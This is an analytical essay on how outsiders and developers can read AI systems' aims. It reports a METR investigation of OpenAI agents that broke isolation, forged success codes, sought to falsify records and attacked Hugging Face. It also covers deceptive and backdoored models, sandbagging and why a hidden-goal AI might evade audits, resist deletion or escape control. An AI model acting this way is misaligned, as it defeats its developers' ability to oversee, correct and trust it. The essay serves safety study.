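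METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages. They soon worked out how to produce the secret codes that would prove success, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained improperly. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how this scorer worked, although OpenAI was not running any such check.

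This is a good result for reading intentions from written reasoning. The agents discussed their plans openly in their traces and showed little interest in disguising them, though many wanted to falsify the record of their actions. An agent trained to hold a planted goal and not confess it is harder to read. But the natural case was harder in another way, because the plan developed over several days across hundreds of agents, while an AuditBench investigator questions one model at a time.

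### Who is allowed to look

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, relied on OpenAI for almost everything it examined. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at the company over three visits. During the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that the transcripts covered agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

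Neither of METR's two main sources, the message board and the transcripts, included activations. METR could not collect any by querying the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. This was a reasonable precaution with a dangerous model, but it also meant that nobody could rerun the agents with one detail changed.

The investigators did not trace the behaviour to the models' training either. One researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed one another's instructions. The terms of the investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some information about how it trained the main model. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigations to cover how training produced such behaviour, including whether particular reinforcement learning runs encouraged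 it. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that these assistants often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and it could not rule out that the assistants had lied.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. It also acknowledges that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR needed the company's continuing goodwill, unlike American inspectors in the Soviet Union after 1987, who had a treaty right to inspect.

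Access to a model therefore depends heavily on who is looking:

| Assessor | Training data | Weights and activations | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invited evaluator | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees |
| User of an open-weight model | Usually not | Yes | Yes |
| Outsider facing a closed model | No | No | Seldom in full |

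Even a developer has to use its access to benefit from it. Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its current system for monitoring traces would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but the system was not running at the time.

Outsiders can do much of the research that a developer can if they use open-weight models. AuditBench, the bad-advice experiments and the challenge to subliminal learning all relied on such models. Outsiders usually lack the training data, however, and the largest models are expensive to run. Henry suggests that outsiders who want to monitor a closed model could feed the same text to a smaller open-weight model and examine that model instead. This might show that a conversation concerns deception. It is much less likely to show what the closed model intends, since even models trained on the same bad advice differed in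 which examples influenced them most.

An outsider studying a closed model is in much the same position as a government studying a rival. The outsider can watch what the model does and read what the developer publishes, but the developer holds the most informative records and has an interest in how they look. According to Henry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano complained in a lecture that the evidence needed to forecast the next few months is "closely held proprietary information" inside AI companies.

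The outsider's one advantage over a government is that it can question the model as often as it likes. AuditBench shows that good questioning can reveal a great deal, but its best tools require control over the raw text the model receives, which a company's ordinary chat window does not provide.

The outsider also has to judge both the model and the company that vouches for it. A company that has found something alarming can still publish a reassuring report, at least until someone exposes the omission. It would risk much more by letting independent investigators choose which transcripts, training runs and weights to examine, so such an offer would be closer to a costly signal. OpenAI's invitation to METR was partly an offer of this kind. The company handed over a large amount of embarrassing material, but it set the dates under investigation and kept control of the model.

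## Whether an AI system could hide its aims while it waits to become stronger

Some researchers fear that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with those its developers intended, would pass its audits and behave well until nobody could stop it. Many Western analysts believe China followed a similar strategy for about twenty years after 1989. Comparing the two shows what a patient rival has to keep secret, and for how long.

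### What "hide and bide" meant

The strategy is named after the Chinese phrase *taoguang yanghui*, which literally means concealing one's talents and withdrawing from view. People usually attribute it to Deng Xiaoping, who urged calm and restraint after Western governments imposed sanctions over the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, but it is less clear whether he meant it as a strategy. His successor, Jiang Zemin, put the phrase in a list of principles for Chinese diplomats in the late 1990s. Officials seem to have promoted it from about 1996 partly to restrain hardliners at home, especially in the armed forces.

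In its 2002 report on Chinese military power, the Pentagon translated the phrase as "hide our capabilities and bide our time", and it kept the wording in six later editions. Xiong Guangkai, a former deputy chief of the Chinese general staff, called this a mistranslation in a 2010 article. He complained that it suggested a country hiding its strength until it could make a comeback, and that China's enemies were using it to spread fear.

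A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2010) describes a generous and a sinister reading of China's strategy. On the generous reading, China should develop its economy and avoid frightening anyone, while on the sinister one, it should avoid alarming its neighbours until the right moment to strike them. According to the commentary, China's recent conduct at sea, in space and in cyberspace made the sinister reading increasingly plausible.

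Doshi (2021), in *The long game*, draws on a large collection of Communist Party documents to argue in detail that China has followed a hidden strategy. It quietly weakened American power over it from 1989 to 2008, then laid the foundations for dominating Asia, and more recently began to seek global leadership. In his account, Beijing changed course when its view of American power changed. The Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made the United States look more threatening, and the 2008 financial crisis made it look weaker. At a Brookings event, he linked the early period to "hide capabilities and bide time", which he treats as a formal party guideline. Mastro (2022) summarises this as a policy of reducing American influence without exposing China's own hegemonic intentions.

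Some doubt that China has a grand strategy. Wang Jisi of Peking University, whom Doshi quotes, says that no strategy could cover all of China's interests. Party documents are better evidence than public speeches, but Doshi acknowledges that no single document sets out the whole plan, so he assembles it from many. The timing he describes also fits a less alarming explanation, since a country with modest aims might become bolder as it grew richer and its main rival stumbled.

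The phrase itself is poor evidence for either reading, because a weak country would do well to avoid attention whether its plans were peaceful or aggressive.

### Why established powers let their rivals grow

David Edelstein, a political scientist at Georgetown University, asks in *Over the Horizon* (2017) why states so often help a rising rival that might become dangerous, when they have an obvious reason to stop it early. He explains in Georgetown College's *Summer Reading* (2018) that he started with US cooperation with China, which came when many people expected the United States to hold China back. He then found a lot of cooperation early in past power shifts too.

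He explains this by leaders' time horizons, or how much weight they give the distant future compared with the next few years. An established power can take on the burden of constraining a rival now, or wait and perhaps face a greater burden later. Waiting can be attractive because the rival may never become strong or may turn out friendly, and the two can trade in the meantime. Takshashila Institution's *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, a review of the book, notes that a rising power therefore benefits from keeping others uncertain about its prospects and intentions.

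Suppose an established power would lose 10 units by confronting a rising power now. If it waited, it would gain 3 from trade but lose 50 later if the rising power proved hostile. At a 20% chance of hostility, it would lose 7 on average by waiting (20% of 50, less 3), so it waits. It would confront the rising power if it put the chance above 26%. A single stolen document that a hostile government was twice as likely to have written as a benign one would raise the chance to 33%, and the established power would act before the rising power had time to grow stronger.

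Edelstein's four historical cases are Germany after 1871, the United States in the late nineteenth century, Germany in the 1920s, and the Soviet Union after 1945. Britain let the United States dominate the Americas partly because Germany was a more urgent problem. In the 1920s Britain was preoccupied with its economy, and the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, saw that early aggression would damage Germany's long-term aims. Edelstein writes on Zeringue's blog (2017) that whether Stresemann's reassurances were sincere mattered less than whether they made other powers comfortable with easing the pressure on Germany, which they did.

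In September 1925, Stresemann wrote privately to the former German crown prince that Germany should recover Danzig and the Polish Corridor, but should use finesse for the time being. The letter became public only after his death. His goal was hardly a secret, because Germany was openly refusing to guarantee its eastern border. But he had to keep quiet about his plans, and foreign governments could not tell how or when he intended to change that border. Historians still disagree about the letter because he was writing to a nationalist whose support he wanted.

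Established powers sometimes use what Edelstein calls litmus tests, usually proposals whose acceptance or rejection might reveal a rival's intentions. Edelstein himself has doubts about these tests, according to the Takshashila Institution. A state that suspects it is being tested has reason to behave well, while one that doesn't see the test's significance may see little harm in being assertive. A similar problem arose when OpenAI's models misjudged the purpose of a safety test.

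Modern War Institute's *David M. Edelstein, Over The Horizon* praises Edelstein's book but objects that he never says how to measure a leader's time horizon. The gap is serious because, without a measure, a scholar could explain any cooperation by saying the leaders must have been short-sighted. But Edelstein also argues that a rising power can be patient only while its rivals are unsure enough of its aims to tolerate its growth, and that argument doesn't depend on measuring time horizons.

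### What a waiting AI would have to get past

A misaligned AI would have even more reason to be patient than a rising state, because a developer that discovered its aims could delete it within hours, with no risk of war. The developer also has a reason to put off inspecting the model closely, since it earns money now and may never do any harm.

A state can keep its plans in the heads of a few leaders, whereas a model's dispositions have to be somewhere in its weights, which the developer holds. To hide an aim, the model would have to keep it out of its reasoning traces, its activations and its answers to auditors, across millions of conversations that the developer can record. None of the checks on these is reliable, as the missed behaviours in AuditBench showed, but the model would need to get past all of them.

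An AI system hiding its aims would also have to evade tools that nobody has invented yet. A developer can save a model's weights and examine them again three years later. If the methods have improved by then, the developer may find an aim that no one could have detected when the model was new. Historians cannot question Stresemann again, though they can reread his letters with new questions in mind.

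Retraining is another obstacle to keeping a hidden aim, though perhaps a weaker one than it seems. An aim that never affects a scored answer does not lower the model's score, so training has no direct tendency to remove it. But because training does not tend to preserve the aim either, months of training on other tasks might alter it by accident. A model that understood this could behave well during training so that its developer would have nothing to correct.

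In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether hidden behaviour survives retraining. They taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. The experiment shows that hidden behaviour can survive retraining, but not how often it would arise on its own, because the researchers had trained the models to behave this way.

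An AI model also has less time to wait than a state does. By Doshi's account, China waited nineteen years, and the Communist Party was still in power to benefit. Developers often replace a model within months. If a hidden aim had a 50% chance of passing from each model to its replacement, it would have about a 6% chance of surviving four replacements. A model about to be retired would gain nothing by waiting unless it expected its successor to share its aim. It might act early, while it was still weak and its developer could stop it.

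### Whether AI is harder to read than a human enemy

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that AI would be harder to assess than a human adversary. He applies Fearon's account of war to a future in which AI systems are roughly as powerful as humans, can reason strategically and have goals that conflict with people's.

In Fearon's account, if two sides disagree about who would win a war, they may fail to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of a prize worth 1. If people put their chance of winning at 90% and the AI systems put theirs at 60%, people expect 0.72 from war and the AI systems expect 0.48. These add up to 1.2, which is more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both. If they agreed on the odds, their expectations would add up to 0.8, leaving 0.2 to bargain over.

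Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely. Nobody knows how to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory, and no one has fought a war of this kind. The fighting might be over data and computer networks, where experience of ordinary wars is little help. AI systems are also hard to interpret and can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. People may also be overconfident, because many doubt that AI could be anything but an obedient tool.

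Most of these reasons concern an AI system's strength, and only a few concern its aims. A developer could be sure that a model was hostile without knowing whether it could win. So Goldstein's argument does not show that an AI's aims are harder to read than a government's.

It does affect the other half of "hide and bide", the hiding of capabilities. A model that deliberately did badly on dangerous tasks would look too weak to worry about, and its developer might keep relying on controls that the model could already defeat. The developer has a better chance of discovering this than a government has of discovering a rival's hidden strength, because a government cannot order a rival's army to attack a mock city at full strength. The developer can fine-tune a copy of the model to do its best on a task, or give it new tools and see what it achieves.

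The waiting system also cannot be sure when it has become strong enough, and it cannot easily practise without being noticed. If it overestimates its strength, it will reveal its aims in a failed attempt. This is some comfort to its developer, though a failed attempt could still do a lot of damage.

### Aims that do not exist yet

Rosato's argument about changing intentions applies to AI because an inspection can find only the aims a model has at the time. A model might be harmless when its developer examines it and acquire a hostile aim afterwards. Germany between the wars shows how much such a change can matter. A British official who had read all of Stresemann's letters would have learned nothing from them about what Hitler would do in 1939.

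A model with fixed weights can still form a new plan in response to what it reads, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did over several days, though this is not quite how a government changes its mind. If an auditor had examined the agents' weights the week before, the weights would not have contained the plan, only whatever made the agents likely to form one in those circumstances.

Jervis's predictive definition of intention helps here. An assessor can put a copy of the model in circumstances that might turn it hostile and see what it does, without waiting for those circumstances to arise. No one could have put the German leaders of 1925 through the crises of the 1930s in advance. The method works only for circumstances that someone thinks of and can imitate convincingly.

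Successor models make the problem harder, because new weights need a new inspection. But the developer controls when each successor takes over, and can examine it before giving it any authority. Bismarck's foreign counterparts had no chance to examine Wilhelm II before he took charge of German policy. A careful developer would also examine how the new model was trained, especially if the old one had written some of the data. Subliminal learning is too fragile to pass on an aim reliably, but it shows that reading the training data may not be enough.

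The 6% figure above may also be too reassuring, because it rests on the assumption that each model must pass its aim on to the next. Similar training could instead produce similar aims in each new model independently. This might happen because, as Goldstein points out, an AI system can usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, with greater resources and autonomy. Two successive models with quite different goals might therefore both have a reason to escape their developer's control, even if neither had any information about the other.

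### What a developer would do after an alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, doubt that reading an AI's thoughts would be enough. Industry figures have told them that no AI could deceive people with full access to its "brain". In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reply that researchers are still bad at reading those thoughts, and ask what would happen if researchers became good at it and an alarm went off.

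They suspect that engineers would retrain the model until the alarm stopped, which might only teach it to hide its thoughts from the detector. They argue that this is likely because a capable AI with different preferences really would get more of what it wants by subverting its operators, and the skills that help it notice other advantages would help it notice this one. A developer can learn from an alarm that something is wrong, but not how to build a system that cares about the right things.

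Experiments can partly test the technical part of this argument. Goodfire's experiment with small models is weak evidence about a superhuman system, but it shows that such training can teach a model something other than hiding.

Besides retraining, the developer can return to a version of the model saved before the problem appeared, look for the data that caused it, or keep the model away from sensitive work. Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that each of these only delays the problem unless somebody discovers how to give an AI good aims. That seems right, but the delay also keeps a waiting system from becoming stronger.

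Their doubt about whether developers would stop is harder to answer. OpenAI shut down the main model in the Hugging Face attack only afterwards, and the monitoring that could have warned it earlier was not running. Edelstein's theory also gives a reason for pessimism. A company's competitors are an immediate threat, as Germany was to Britain around 1900, while the danger from its own model is distant and uncertain. The company will be tempted to discount a warning about the model, and because false alarms can be as common as real ones, a manager with a product to launch can always suppose that this one is false.

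A developer could reduce the temptation by deciding in advance how it will respond to a given level of evidence, and by letting outsiders see the alarms. The outsiders would need the power to delay a release, because being able only to write a report afterwards does not change the company's incentives much.

### Why knowing the other side's aims may not prevent a conflict

Goldstein's paper also describes a danger that remains even when a developer has discovered all of an AI system's aims. This danger is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to conflict, but one side has no reason to trust the other to keep the bargain later. This often happens when power is shifting, because the side growing stronger can later demand better terms.

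In a two-period example, a declining side and a rising side divide a prize worth 1 in each period. If they fight in the first period, the winner takes the prize in both periods, but the war destroys 20% of it in each period. The declining side has a 90% chance of winning a war in the first period. If they keep the peace, its chance of winning a war in the second period falls to 10%.

If the declining side fights now, it has a 90% chance of getting 0.8 in each of two periods, which is worth 1.44. Under peace, it can get at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period, fighting would give it only a 10% chance of 0.8, worth 0.08, so the rising side need not offer it more than that. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.08 to the declining side, so it fights.

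| Outcome | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first period | 1.44 | 0.16 |
| Peace, then the rising side offers as little as it can | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| Peace, then the rising side offers as much as it would rather than fight | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Peace, and the rising side keeps a promise to share equally | 1.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, the rising side uses its new strength fully. In the third row, it concedes more. War would by then be worth 0.72 to the rising side, so it would give up as much as 0.28 to avoid one. That still leaves the declining side with less than it would expect from fighting straight away.

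Both sides would be better off with the equal split in the last row than with war. But when the second period comes, the rising side can get 0.72 by fighting and only 0.5 by keeping its word. The declining side can foresee this, so it attacks. Better intelligence would not prevent the war, because the declining side has already read its rival perfectly. Goldstein mentions Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor as an attack meant to prevent a shift in power.

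He expects AI to shift power quickly because models have improved steadily with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities abruptly, and may come to improve themselves. He adds that some bargains would themselves shift power. For example, if people agreed to give up the ability to switch an AI system off, they could no longer enforce the rest of the agreement. States have similar trouble bargaining over high ground such as the Golan Heights, because whoever holds it gains a military advantage.

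At present the figures for a developer and its model are far more lopsided than in the example. The developer's chance of winning is close to 100%, and its equivalent of a preventive war is deleting a file or retraining the model. It can therefore act on much weaker evidence than a government can. But the model can foresee this. A system that admitted to different goals would expect its developer to change or delete it, and the developer could not easily promise otherwise. Goldstein notes that a rising side that expects an attack may strike first. If it is too weak to do that, it has a strong reason to keep quiet about its goals. He suggests that giving AI systems property rights and letting them trade with people would make peace worth more to them, which would help only if they expected people to respect those rights.

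### What inspection would have to establish

The rising side in the example breaks its promise because it cares only about its share of the prize. Suppose instead that its goal included not exploiting its later strength, and that the declining side could verify this and be sure it would last. The equal split would then be credible. It would give the declining side 1.5, more than the 1.44 it expects from war, so there would be no reason to fight. An AI system that wanted what its developers wanted would not need to bargain with them.

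States can rarely offer such proof, because even a sincere leader cannot guarantee what the next one will do. A developer might come closer by inspecting the AI system, and would not need certainty. The declining side gets 1.5 if the rising side keeps its promise of an equal split and 1.08 if it doesn't. Peace is then the better choice if the rising side is more than about 86% likely to keep its promise.

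Suppose that only a hidden goal could make the system break its promise. The weaker audit in the earlier AuditBench example left a 16% chance of such a goal, so it would fall just short of this threshold. The stronger audit left a 3% chance, which would be enough. A bigger promise would lower the threshold: if the rising side promised 80% of the second prize, the declining side would need to be only 50% sure that the promise would be kept. But a hostile system loses nothing by promising more, so the offer should not add to anyone's confidence.

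These audits look for unwanted goals, but the bargain requires the assessor to know that the system would hold back even when it could win and its developer could no longer correct it. Good behaviour under supervision does not establish this, because a system waiting for its chance could behave just as well. A developer cannot safely put the system in that position, and a capable model may recognise a simulation of it. The evidence would therefore have to come largely from understanding how the model makes such choices, and interpretability researchers are far from understanding a whole network that well.

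The goal would also have to last while the system became stronger. Fixed weights help preserve it when a model gains power only from money, copies of itself or access to important systems. But a large part of the growth that Goldstein describes comes from training new models, whose weights are different. A developer can be most confident that a model's goals will last once it has stopped improving that model, but it has to assess the replacement afresh.

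Smaller shifts in power would make this less dangerous. If the declining side's chance of winning fell from 90% to 60% instead of to 10%, its threat to fight in the second period would be worth 0.48. Peace could then give it 1.48 in total, slightly more than war, even if it did not trust the rising side's promises. In the example, peace is possible as long as the chance stays above 55%. Goldstein cites work by Fearon suggesting that rational rivals may be able to bargain their way through gradual shifts in power, and he recommends limiting how fast AI capabilities grow. If a developer gave each new model only a little more power than the last and could still withdraw that power, its reading of the model's aims would need to stay correct only until the next inspection.
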